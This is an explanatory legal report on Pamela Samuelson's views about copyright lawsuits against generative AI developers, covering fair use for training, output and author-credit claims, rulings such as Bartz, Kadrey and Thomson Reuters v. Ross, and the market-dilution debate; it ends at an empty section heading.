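# Pamela Samuelson on generative AI, copyright and liability for training

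## Who Samuelson is and what the lawsuits claim

Pamela Samuelson is a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies copyright and digital technology. Since 2023 she has analysed the lawsuits that authors, artists, programmers and publishers have brought against developers of generative AI, systems that produce text, images, music or code at a user's request. Most of these suits concern training data, the works that a developer copies and processes to build a model. Samuelson thinks American copyright law leaves room for much of that copying. She also thinks plaintiffs often add two weak claims, one about what the models produce and one about missing author credits.

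Samuelson is the Richard M. Sherman Distinguished Professor of Law and Information at Berkeley and codirects the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology. These titles come from *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (Chayes, Samuelson and Nagaraj, 2026), the transcript of a November 2025 panel. Her *Science* article *Generative AI meets copyright* (2023) gave an early account of the lawsuits. She has also covered the cases in her column for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a society for computing professionals.

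Her critics point to her affiliations. RightsTech's *Copyright and AI*, a report on a keynote she gave to rights owners in early 2024, lists her as co-founder and chair of Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely. It also says she sits on the boards of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, two digital-rights groups, and had a leading role in the American Law Institute's controversial restatement of copyright law. RightsTech called her a "vocal skeptic of expansive views of copyright protections", which seems fair. Authors Alliance's positions are not evidence of hers, though. Her predictions have had mixed results in court so far, and that record is a better test of her analysis than her affiliations are.

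### What developers copy, and which rights that touches

To build a model, a developer first collects material, either by using software to crawl open websites and save what it finds or by downloading a collection that someone else has assembled. Staff then clean and sort the material into a dataset. In *Generative AI Meets Copyright Law*, an October 2023 talk to a Berkeley computing class, Samuelson (2023) explained that both steps make copies.

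Training comes next. For a language model, software splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into lists of numbers. Training then adjusts the model's internal values, called parameters, to reflect which tokens tend to follow or appear near others. Image generators are trained differently. Chayes and colleagues describe adding random noise to a picture, training a neural network to remove it, and then giving the network a noisy image from which to "recover" a picture that never existed. Both kinds of training produce a model made up of a very large set of numbers. A large general-purpose model on which companies build many products is called a foundation model. Whether those numbers contain a copy of anyone's work is contested, and one of the oldest cases now depends on the answer.

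Copyright automatically covers any original work once its author fixes it in tangible form, whether it is a novel or a Reddit post. It lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, or 95 years from publication for a company's work, so nearly everything on the open web is in copyright. The owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, distribute copies, perform or display it publicly, and make derivative works such as translations and musical arrangements. Crawling and dataset-building involve the reproduction right. If the finished model counts as a copy, releasing it also involves the distribution right, and the model's outputs may involve the right to make derivative works.

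These rights have limits. Copyright protects an author's original expression, such as the sequence of words in a poem, and leaves ideas, facts, methods and styles free for anyone. And fair use, a rule in section 107 of the Copyright Act, permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors:

- the purpose of the use
- the nature of the work
- the amount taken
- the effect on the market for the work

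Since 1994, courts have given a lot of weight to whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a further purpose or different character from the original.

Samuelson's usual illustration is Google's scanning of millions of library books. Google copied whole books without permission to build a searchable index that showed users short snippets. An appeals court held that this was fair use. It found the purpose highly transformative because an index serves a different purpose from the books themselves. The nature of the books favored neither side. Copying entire books was reasonable because indexing a text requires copying it, and the snippets were too scattered to undermine authors' incentive to write. Samuelson says the first and fourth factors usually decide a case, and that a finding of transformative purpose tends to influence the other factors.

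### Three questions

In the October 2023 lecture, Samuelson sorted the lawsuits into three questions: when copying works as training data infringes copyright, when a model's outputs are infringing derivative works, and when removing copyright management information (details such as author and title attached to a work) violates section 1202 of the copyright statute. She told the students that the first worried her most and that she did not find the other two claims persuasive. Two years later she still called the training claims "the big kahuna".

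### Outputs as derivative works

In January 2023, the artist Sarah Andersen and others sued Midjourney, DeviantArt and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. They argued that every image Stable Diffusion produces is an infringing derivative work because it derives from the pictures in the training data. They called the system a "collage tool".

In *Generative AI meets copyright*, Samuelson answered that "derived from" has a narrower meaning in copyright law than in ordinary speech. Courts have long required the second work to take a substantial amount of the first work's original expression. The artists conceded in their complaint that outputs were generally unlikely to match any particular training image closely. Users can ask for a picture in the style of a named painter, but copyright doesn't protect style, so the output would infringe only if it also resembled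 the expression in a specific work by that painter. She thought this would be rare because the model groups abstract representations drawn from enormous numbers of pictures, and the larger and more varied the collection, the less recognizable any one picture should be in the output.

She acknowledged that outputs could infringe. Mickey Mouse appears in many training images, and a developer who neither removes duplicates nor filters outputs may produce a system that draws Mickey on request. Her slides included pictures of Snoopy generated by Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. She also cited a finding that about 1% of the suggestions from Copilot, a coding assistant, matched code in its training data, but left open whether that was enough for liability.

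When AI output infringes a copyright, the user who typed the prompt may be the direct infringer. The developer could still be liable indirectly if it can control what users do and profits from the infringement. But the Supreme Court's decision on Sony's Betamax video recorder shields the maker of a technology with substantial lawful uses. Samuelson asked her students whether generative AI qualifies for that protection.

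The early rulings in *Andersen* were in line with Samuelson's views. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed all the claims against Midjourney and DeviantArt, with permission to amend, and dismissed the copyright claims of artists who had not registered their works. Andersen's own claim that Stability AI had infringed by training on her art survived, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt*.

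Orrick was more receptive to the amended complaint. In August 2024 he found it plausible that the model is itself an infringing copy, because it embodies the artists' works in transformed form, and that distributing the model amounts to distributing those works. According to NYU JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, he made both theories depend on whether the system contains the works in some form. He would return to that question at summary judgment, where a judge can rule without a trial if the material facts are not in dispute.

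This is awkward for Samuelson, who had written in *Science* that the allegation that Stable Diffusion contains copies of its training images is factually and technically inaccurate. Orrick has not found otherwise, since a judge at that stage assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. But her own Mickey Mouse example suggests that her statement was too broad. If a model can reproduce a picture that appeared many times in its training data, its parameters must retain something of that picture. By October she acknowledged in her slides that a model may "memorize" such works. A safer claim would be that most training images leave no recoverable copy, which would have to be tested with evidence about particular works.

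The court had planned a trial for September 2026, but PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that an order of 28 September 2026 set the next major hearing for 29 September 2027, with no trial date. Copyright claims are still going forward against all four defendants, who now include Runway.

The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) recounts in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* that in December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, also allowed claims that OpenAI's outputs infringe copyright to proceed past the pleading stage. Samuelson's argument rebuts the claim that every output infringes, but plaintiffs can still try to show that certain outputs do.

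### Removal of copyright management information

In an early case, *Doe v. GitHub*, four anonymous programmers sued the code-hosting service GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. OpenAI had trained its Codex model on billions of lines of public code, much of it under open-source licences that let anyone reuse the code if they credit its author. GitHub and OpenAI then used Codex to build Copilot. The programmers said that the credits and copyright notices had been lost in the process.

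In *Legal Challenges to Generative AI, Part I* (July 2023), Samuelson found it odd that the complaint accused the companies of software piracy but did not claim copyright infringement. She suggested that the programmers may not yet have registered their copyrights, which US owners must do before suing for infringement. Or they may have wanted to avoid a fight over fair use, which may not be a defence to claims under section 1202 or for breach of licence. Section 1202 also appeals to plaintiffs because it allows statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proof of actual loss. The programmers asked for $9 billion, which at the minimum rate means 3.6 million violations.

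Samuelson doubted that they could prove their case, because the statute requires two kinds of knowledge. The defendant must have removed the information intentionally, or distributed copies knowing that it was gone, and must also have known, or had reason to know, that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. Her Communications of the ACM column compared the case with *Stevens v. CoreLogic*. When CoreLogic's software shrank photographs of houses for property listings, it dropped the invisible data that named the photographer. The photographer lost because he showed neither that CoreLogic had removed the data on purpose nor that its absence would help anyone infringe. A program that strips notices out of code while preparing it for training looks rather similar to CoreLogic's software.

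The trial court allowed the claim to proceed in May 2023 but later dismissed it. Sinatra (2024), in *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, explains that the work lacking the information had to be identical to the original, a requirement that had little to do with knowledge. The programmers appealed, and in September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) because Copilot writes new code that never carried the information, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing work.

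Samuelson was right about the result, though the judges reached it by different reasoning. The ruling covers only what Copilot produces. The claim Samuelson described in 2023 was about inputs, that notices had been stripped from programs OpenAI ingested as training data. The court held that the programmers had forfeited their theory about inputs and did not decide it. Another plaintiff could still raise that theory, and the programmers still have two claims for breach of contract.

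(Authors Alliance filed an amicus brief in the appeal, meaning an argument from someone outside the case, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge filed another. Those are the organisations' positions. Samuelson's are in her column.)

Other courts have reached mixed results. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Meta had removed this kind of information from art used in training, though the artist may try again. In New York, Judge Stein ruled in December 2025 that claims of intentional removal against OpenAI could go forward.

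### The argument in *Science*

Samuelson published *Generative AI meets copyright* in July 2023, before Stability AI had set out its main defences, so much of the article predicts what the company would argue. She discussed the artists' suit, the GitHub suit and a third by Getty Images, which accused Stability AI of copying 12 million of its photographs.

In one defence, Samuelson argued that training extracts facts about works and correlations among their elements, and that copyright has never protected facts. Another defence relied on the role of LAION, a German non-profit that had compiled the dataset, a list of 5.85 billion links to images with text descriptions. European law lets non-profit research organisations copy works for text and data mining. This helps LAION more than Stability AI, because the list contains no pictures and whoever trains on it must still fetch them. Samuelson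 accepted that training requires at least temporary copies, and Stability AI would need fair use for those.

Samuelson thought Stability AI had good arguments for fair use. It could cite the Google Books ruling on the purpose of its use, and argue that a model cannot be trained on images without copying them whole. It could also cite *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court weighed the public benefit of a use against the copyright owner's lost revenue. The plaintiffs could cite the Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, which had just narrowed the idea of transformative use. Getty already sold licences for training, which made its claim of market harm stronger than the artists'.

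A model's outputs could also weaken the defence. In *Sega v. Accolade*, an appeals court allowed Accolade to copy Sega's software to learn how to make compatible games. Samuelson thought the defence would have faltered if Accolade had aimed to take Sega's expression. By the same reasoning, training is harder to defend if the model often produces infringing images. Overall, she thought Stability AI had a reasonable chance of winning.

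She also wrote that if the plaintiffs won, the only lawful generative AI systems in the United States might be those trained on public-domain works or under licence, because copyright protects almost everything online and developers could not rely on fair use. The same reasoning would apply to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and to everyone who had built a product or a research project on such systems. Developers might move to countries with friendlier rules, such as Israel, whose Ministry of Justice had treated training as fair use earlier that year.

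The prediction assumes a broad win on training itself. A court could instead rule for Getty because Getty already had a licensing business, without ruling against training on freely posted web pages. Samuelson's history was also a little selective. In *Science* she wrote that copyright owners' court challenges to player pianos, cable television, video recorders and MP3 players had all failed. Three months later, her lecture slides also listed successful challenges to the file-sharing services Napster and Grokster and the television-streaming company Aereo.

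In April 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss most of Getty's suit against Stability AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). By then, two judges in the same state had ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that using books to train a model can be fair use.

RightsTech counted 16 suits in early 2024, and Samuelson counted 59 in the United States in November 2025. Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026) put the number of suits of all kinds against AI companies at more than 100 by June 2026, most of them over copyright. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026), written for a rights holders' group, reported eight new AI copyright suits that month. None of these is an exact count of American copyright cases today, but the total is well above 59 and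 probably past 100. Samuelson told her Berkeley audience in 2025 that the courts would likely need five or even ten years to settle whether fair use applies.

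## Judging whether copying for training is fair use

Samuelson thinks the results of copyright owners' past disputes over new copying technologies are a useful guide to the AI cases. Her article *Fair Use Defenses in Disruptive Technology Cases*, prepared for a lecture at UCLA in November 2023, reviews disputes since the 1970s about photocopying, home taping, and digital copying for search engines and research tools. She returned to the subject two years later in a Colorado keynote, transcribed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026).

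Early in the keynote, Samuelson read out a 1982 warning by David Ladd, then head of the US Copyright Office, that copyright was under stress from "marvelous new machines" and that unauthorised copying had become epidemic. Ladd was worried about photocopiers, video recorders and home audio taping.

### Earlier fights over copying

A publisher sued the US government because librarians at the National Institutes of Health were photocopying journal articles for researchers. In the 1970s an appeals court ruled, by four votes to three, that the copying was fair use. The Supreme Court then split four to four, which left that ruling in place. Another court later held that commercial researchers at Texaco could not photocopy articles without paying, and a licensing body, the Copyright Clearance Center, began to collect the fees. When Universal's suit over Sony's Betamax recorder reached the Supreme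 Court, about 5 million American households owned a video recorder. In 1984 the Court held, by a single vote, that recording a television program to watch later was fair use. Napster and Grokster lost their cases and shut down. Google won the Google Books case, a result Samuelson says no one should have expected.

Samuelson concluded from these cases that judges cared most about whether the copying displaced sales of the original. A large number of copies did not prove harm, and speculation about future harm was usually not enough.

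But the record is only partly reassuring for AI developers. The photocopying and Betamax cases could each have gone the other way if one justice had voted differently, so they don't establish a rule that new technology wins. Samuelson doesn't claim that they do, and she told the audience that some of the challenges had succeeded and some had not.

She also thinks generative AI differs from most of these technologies. A video recorder or a file-sharing service gives someone a whole copy to watch or listen to, which she calls consumptive copying. She thinks training is more like Google Books, because software analyses the relationships among words or the contents of images and nobody uses the copy for enjoyment. She calls such uses non-expressive. The politics also differ, because earlier fights usually involved one industry at a time, such as journal publishers or record companies, while generative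 AI has upset all of them.

Unlike Google's index, a model trained on novels can produce a novel. Samuelson treats this mainly as a question about outputs and market harm, separate from the purpose of training. Much of the disagreement over the first factor is about whether judges should make that separation.

### The purpose of training

Developers argue, in Samuelson's summary, that a novelist writes to express ideas or build a world, while OpenAI uses the novel for a very different purpose, as data. The plaintiffs reply that developers make exact copies for commercial gain, often more than once, and add nothing to them.

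Developers rely on two groups of precedents. The first is Google Books and *HathiTrust*, a related ruling about a digital library. The second concerns reverse engineering, where a company copies a rival's program to find out how it works. In *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, courts allowed companies to copy whole programs because the companies needed to reach parts that copyright does not protect. Developers argue that training is similar because it copies a book's expression only to extract unprotected facts and patterns. Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, identifies these as the cases AI companies rely on and rejects the argument the companies base on them.

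The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* made fair use rulings harder to predict. Andy Warhol made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine for an issue about Prince. Goldsmith licensed her own photographs for much the same use. The Court held that a new style or meaning did not give the foundation's use a sufficiently different purpose. So a defendant can't win the first fair use factor just by showing that the work adds something new. A judge has to ask what the specific use was for and whether the original already served that purpose.

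The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief in the OpenAI litigation that *Warhol* significantly undermines the older rulings developers rely on. It also says Google Books, the image-search cases and the reverse-engineering cases all involved different facts. The second argument seems stronger. A search index and a novel still serve different purposes after *Warhol*, so Google would probably still win the Google Books case, but it is much less clear that a chatbot is like a search index.

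On the other side, *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* argues that training has a further purpose, developing a new technology, and that *Warhol* requires judges to examine what users generate one use at a time. This approach would protect training and shift most disputes to outputs. Its weak point is how it describes the purpose, because almost any company that copies a rival's work to build a product could say it was developing new technology. A judge who wants to know what the product is for may not accept that answer.

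In Colorado, Samuelson said she didn't think there was "a simple case either way" on whether copying for training is fair use. She also said the plaintiffs had a point, because developers had copied millions of books to make money and paid the authors nothing.

Samuelson objects to treating all training as fair or all of it as unfair. She thinks visual artists face a greater risk of market harm than programmers who posted their source code on GitHub for free, and software has thinner copyright protection than visual art. University researchers who train their own models have a better fair use argument than companies do. But the companies being sued have no reason to point this out, so she worries that a broad ruling against them would also apply to the researchers.

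### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

In June 2025 two federal judges in California issued the first rulings on whether training generative AI is fair use. Both cases were class actions by book authors, one against Anthropic over its Claude models and the other against Meta over Llama. Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* two days before Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Samuelson compared the decisions in a column for the November 2025 issue of Communications of the ACM, which appeared first on a legal blog as Wolters Kluwer's *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?*

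Both judges found the purpose of training highly transformative. The authors had written their books to educate or entertain readers, while the companies analysed the text statistically to build a model. Because the purpose was so different, the judges gave less weight to the companies' commercial motives.

Alsup compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. He said they trained on books "to turn a hard corner and create something different" (quoted in LLRX's *Fair Use in the Age of AI*, 2025). He cited Google Books, *HathiTrust* and a ruling that allowed a plagiarism checker to store students' papers. The following month, Lee (2025) told a Senate committee that both judges had been right about purpose.

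The second factor, the nature of the work, favored the authors. Both judges said the companies had chosen these books because they were expressive. That is hard to reconcile with the developers' claim that they don't care about an author's expression. If Anthropic wanted books because they are well written, it wanted something from their expression, even if no customer would ever see it. Anthropic's best answer is probably that a model learns how good prose works, which copyright does not protect.

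Copying a whole work usually counts against a defendant under the third factor. When the purpose is transformative, however, judges ask whether the defendant copied a reasonable amount for that purpose, so the third factor depends largely on the first. Both judges thought copying entire books was reasonable for training.

Alsup considered three uses. He ruled for Anthropic on training its models and scanning printed books it had bought, but against it on storing a collection of pirated books.

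Meta won its motion in *Kadrey*, but Judge Chhabria made clear that it won because the authors' lawyers had argued the wrong kind of market harm. He thought other plaintiffs might well defeat a fair use defence with evidence of market dilution, the harm that a flood of AI-made works could do to the market for human ones.

### Books from shadow libraries

Both companies had taken books from shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated copies. Samuelson puts the number that Anthropic downloaded at 7 million.

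The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* argued that using pirated books should be enough to defeat Meta's fair use defence, and Meta argued that the piracy was irrelevant. Chhabria disagreed with both. He noted that the Supreme Court had twice suggested that fair use depends on whether the use is objectively fair, regardless of the user's good or bad faith, and he concluded that the piracy did not "move the needle" in this case. Samuelson overstated this in her Silicon Flatirons keynote when she said that the pirated books made no difference to him at all.

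Alsup was much harsher. He wrote that pirating books a company could have obtained lawfully is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately trains on the copies and then discards them. He said that Anthropic should have bought the books for its library, and that all four fair use factors weighed against that use.

Judge Alsup treated acquiring a book and training on it as separate acts that each needed justification, while Judge Chhabria treated the download as a step towards training and judged it mainly by that purpose. Under Alsup's approach, a developer can win the argument about training and still owe large damages for how it got the books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.

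Samuelson called the two decisions "mixed bags". She thought *Bartz* was more encouraging for developers than *Kadrey*, and that appeals were likely, with uncertain outcomes. She criticized Chhabria's reasoning on market dilution, but she doesn't say in her Wolters Kluwer column which judge was right about piracy. That gap is significant because many developers have used shadow libraries, and a court could accept everything she says about transformative purpose and still follow Alsup on piracy.

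### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first appeals court to rule on AI training ruled less favorably for developers. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, decided a dispute between Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, and Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had closed in 2021. Ross had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It wrote no text of its own, so it was not generative AI.

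The facts are in the opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Ross needed examples to teach its software which passages answer which questions, so it hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a case, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes. (Samuelson told her Colorado audience that Ross had obtained 25,000 headnotes, which seems to confuse them with the memos.)

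In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, thought a jury should decide whether the copying was fair. He changed his mind in Bibas (2025), *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, ruling for Thomson Reuters without a trial and remarking that wisdom "does not always find me". He compared an editor choosing what to put in a headnote to a sculptor deciding what to carve from a block of marble.

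Samuelson and some colleagues filed a brief in the case opposing that view. She said in Colorado that any copyright protection headnotes might have is "super thin", and that the public's interest in access to the law matters more. The Third Circuit disagreed and held that the headnotes were creative enough to be protected, but it left open whether a headnote that repeats a court's exact words would qualify. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for misapplying the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

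The reasoning about the purpose of the use matters more for generative AI. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the opinion, reports that Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross used them only inside its training process. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference. But Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so the judges called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

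The court also distinguished both groups of precedents. Google's search tool had a different purpose from the books it indexed and could lead people to buy them, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw and had advertised against it. In the reverse-engineering cases, copying was necessary to reach unprotected material. Ross chose headnotes because they were quicker, and the court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross could instead have written its questions from about ten million court opinions that were free to use.

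The second factor helped Ross slightly because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. The third went against Ross, even though it had copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's headnotes, because each headnote was a complete work and Ross had not needed any of them. Anthropic and Meta won on this factor despite copying whole books. The judges also mentioned Ross's attempts to get into Westlaw under false pretences, and said that bad faith, if it still matters, counted against the company. This leaves the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria open.

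At the Colorado keynote, an audience member who thought Google had won the Google Books case largely because its index pointed people back to the books asked Samuelson why that was missing from the AI rulings. She answered with her point about treating different kinds of works differently, which didn't really address the question. Ten months later, the Third Circuit used the same feature to distinguish Google Books from the case before it.

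The Third Circuit's ruling is a serious problem for one version of Samuelson's argument. If analysing works as data is a different purpose in itself, Ross should have done well on the first factor, since its users never saw a headnote. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, by the law professor Matthew Sag (2025), faults Bibas's trial ruling for ignoring the precedents on non-expressive use, the idea Samuelson applies to training. The Third Circuit did discuss Google Books and the reverse-engineering cases, but Ross still lost.

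Other parts of her analysis still hold. Ross copied from one company to compete with it in a single market. A general-purpose chatbot can debug code, plan a garden or write a romance novel, and only some of those uses overlap with what any one plaintiff sells. Judges who consider what the finished product is for may decide differently for a newspaper whose articles a chatbot can replace than for a programmer who posted code for free. That would be consistent with Samuelson's request that courts distinguish among kinds of works. Developers can also argue that no free stock of modern prose compares with Ross's ten million opinions, although the plaintiffs will answer that developers could have bought licences.

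Copyright owners want to read the decision broadly. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance titled his article *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the court's reasoning in other AI suits almost immediately. But the decision has limited authority in New York and California, where most of the big cases are pending. Trial judges in New York must follow the Second Circuit, which decided Google Books, and those in California must follow the Ninth, which decided *Sega*.

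### The OpenAI litigation

The next important ruling may come from New York. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*, to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that in September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use at summary judgment. On 6 November Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs, and by mid-month he had not ruled on fair use.

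The US Justice Department has backed OpenAI in a statement. Ross tried to use the statement in its own appeal, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost, but its case differed enough from OpenAI's that the loss is weak evidence of how Stein will treat the statement, which does not bind him.

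Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, another law professor, filed an amicus brief supporting neither party. Sag also supported neither side, despite his criticism of Bibas's 2025 ruling against Ross. Authors Alliance, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, which RightsTech had cited to place Samuelson among copyright's sceptics, filed in support of OpenAI and Microsoft.

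## Judging harm to the market and whether licensing could work

Most of the briefs in the OpenAI litigation address the fourth factor, the effect of the copying on the market for the work. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that at least 44 of the 56 briefs discuss market dilution, and that only the licensing market drew more comment.

Under this factor, a judge considers the harm from the defendant's own copying and what would happen if such copying became widespread. The Supreme Court has called this factor "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". In a September 2025 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Samuelson, 2025), Samuelson said that copyright law's main concern is substitution, where people buy the defendant's version even though what they value in it came from the plaintiff. A use with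 a different purpose is less likely to have that effect. Her Wolters Kluwer column gives the example of a rap parody of a popular song, which hardly anyone would buy in place of the original.

At Silicon Flatirons, Samuelson said copyright owners in the older technology cases had rarely supported their warnings of massive losses with evidence. The Napster plaintiffs came closest because they gave the court some data.

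### Three claims a romance novelist could make

Suppose a developer trained a model on a romance novelist's books without asking her. She could claim that the model's outputs replace her books, that the developer should have paid her for a licence, or that AI-generated romances are crowding hers out of the market.

To show that outputs replace her books, she would need to get the model to produce enough of her expression that a reader could skip the original. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* couldn't do this. Judge Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) records that neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Google Books won even though it showed users scattered snippets that could add up to 16% of a book. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary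 judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that the judge in *Bartz* assumed Claude had memorized the books, but that the plaintiffs did not allege any infringing outputs.

Authors now have better evidence. The Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), filed with two other trade groups in the California suit *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, cites two 2026 studies in which researchers extracted long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models. Our novelist would still have to test the model she is suing over, with her own books. Samuelson would also want to know how the novelist got her results, because she is wary of "adversarial prompting", where a plaintiff feeds a system part of a work and asks for something like it. Her caution seems right as far as sales are concerned, since a reader who wants a romance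 novel is unlikely to do this to avoid paying for one.

An author claiming lost licence fees would need evidence that developers pay for books like hers, or soon would. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, then gave up after confirming that a shadow library already had most of the books certain publishers were offering. But neither Alsup nor Chhabria relied on the economic experts on this question. They held that authors have no right to control the market for training licences, so evidence that the market exists would not have helped.

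Market dilution needs the most evidence. A romance novelist can't prove it by comparing texts, because AI-generated romances need not copy a sentence of hers. Chhabria's order suggests that she would have to show that the model at issue can write such books, that they compete with hers, and that they have reduced her sales or probably will. She would also have to compare this threat with what she would face if developers could not train on copyrighted books. That comparison may be the hardest part, because a model trained only on public-domain novels could presumably write some kind of romance too.

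### How market dilution reached the courts

The US Copyright Office endorsed the idea in a May 2025 report on training. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists the harms the Office considered: lost sales, market dilution and lost licensing opportunities. The Office was concerned about the speed and scale at which AI systems can produce works of the same kind as their training data, and gave as one example thousands of AI-generated romance novels reaching the market. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* notes that the Office admitted it was in "uncharted territory".

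Samuelson credits the report with introducing the phrase "market dilution". She says it concludes overall that some training is fair use and some isn't. The Office advises Congress, and judges don't have to follow its views on fair use.

Alsup rejected the theory the following month. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to an explosion of competing works, and said copyright law isn't concerned with that kind of competition. According to Samuelson, he had called the theory "science fiction" at the hearing.

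Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was a poor one, because one person with a language model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time it takes to write one. He argued from the purpose of copyright, which he took to be preserving people's incentive to create. If a reader buys an AI-generated romance instead of a human one, the human author loses a sale whether or not the two books share any wording. Chhabria called this indirect substitution. Earlier judges could ignore it, he said, because they were usually comparing one work with another, or considering a tool such as Google's book index that could not write new books.

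He expected the harm to vary by author. Readers would still buy Agatha Christie's books, but a flood of AI-generated mysteries might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought news articles and gardening books were particularly vulnerable.

The dilution theory didn't help the authors suing Meta. They hadn't mentioned it in their complaint or their motion, and their expert only briefly discussed articles about AI-generated books on Amazon. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but the authors offered no data to contradict its evidence, so Chhabria ruled for Meta. They were also poor plaintiffs for a dilution claim, which a little-known romance writer could have made more strongly. Most of them were famous, and by Chhabria's reasoning, someone who wants Sarah Silverman's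 memoir probably won't buy a chatbot's comic memoir instead.

Chhabria predicted that plaintiffs with evidence of dilution would often win, but he did not need that prediction to rule for Meta, so other judges can ignore it.

### Samuelson's objections

Samuelson calls the theory "novel and unprecedented" and says Chhabria's analysis is "built on one speculation after another". Her legal objection is that copyright encourages people to make new works that don't take protected expression from old ones, even if the new works hurt sales of the old ones, as a second book about mushrooms might.

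Samuelson told Rozenshtein that it would be "completely weird" to call an output an infringement of a book when it expresses the same information in different words. I suspect few copyright lawyers would disagree, but this doesn't answer Chhabria, who wasn't proposing that AI-generated romances infringe anything. The infringement claim was about the copies Meta made for training, and he was asking which consequences of those copies a judge should consider when deciding whether to excuse the copying.

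Rozenshtein also objected that if authors have no right to the market for training licences, it is unclear why they should have a right to avoid dilution. Samuelson said she'd had exactly the same reaction. Chhabria has a reasonable answer here too, since the two theories concern different markets. A claim for lost licence fees assumes that the author was entitled to charge for training, which is the point in dispute. A dilution claim concerns sales of the author's own books, which nobody disputes she is entitled to make.

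Her factual objections are better. In Colorado she asked how anyone would know which romance authors' markets a given AI-generated novel had diluted, or whether it had diluted all of them, and said she didn't think the data existed to answer confidently. She told Rozenshtein that dilution had not happened so far and that someone would have to test it empirically. She also expects human authors to do fairly well, partly because nobody can own the copyright in purely AI-generated text, which makes it hard to earn much from it. I find that last point less convincing, because a person who uploads hundreds of cheap novels to Amazon can take sales from other authors without owning the copyright.

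Samuelson said that romance novels aren't to her taste, but that their authors are copyright owners and "entitled to something". She also accepts that people are anxious about losing work to AI, but she doesn't think copyright can fix that, and sometimes says that "copyright is not a jobs program".

### The evidence and arguments of 2026

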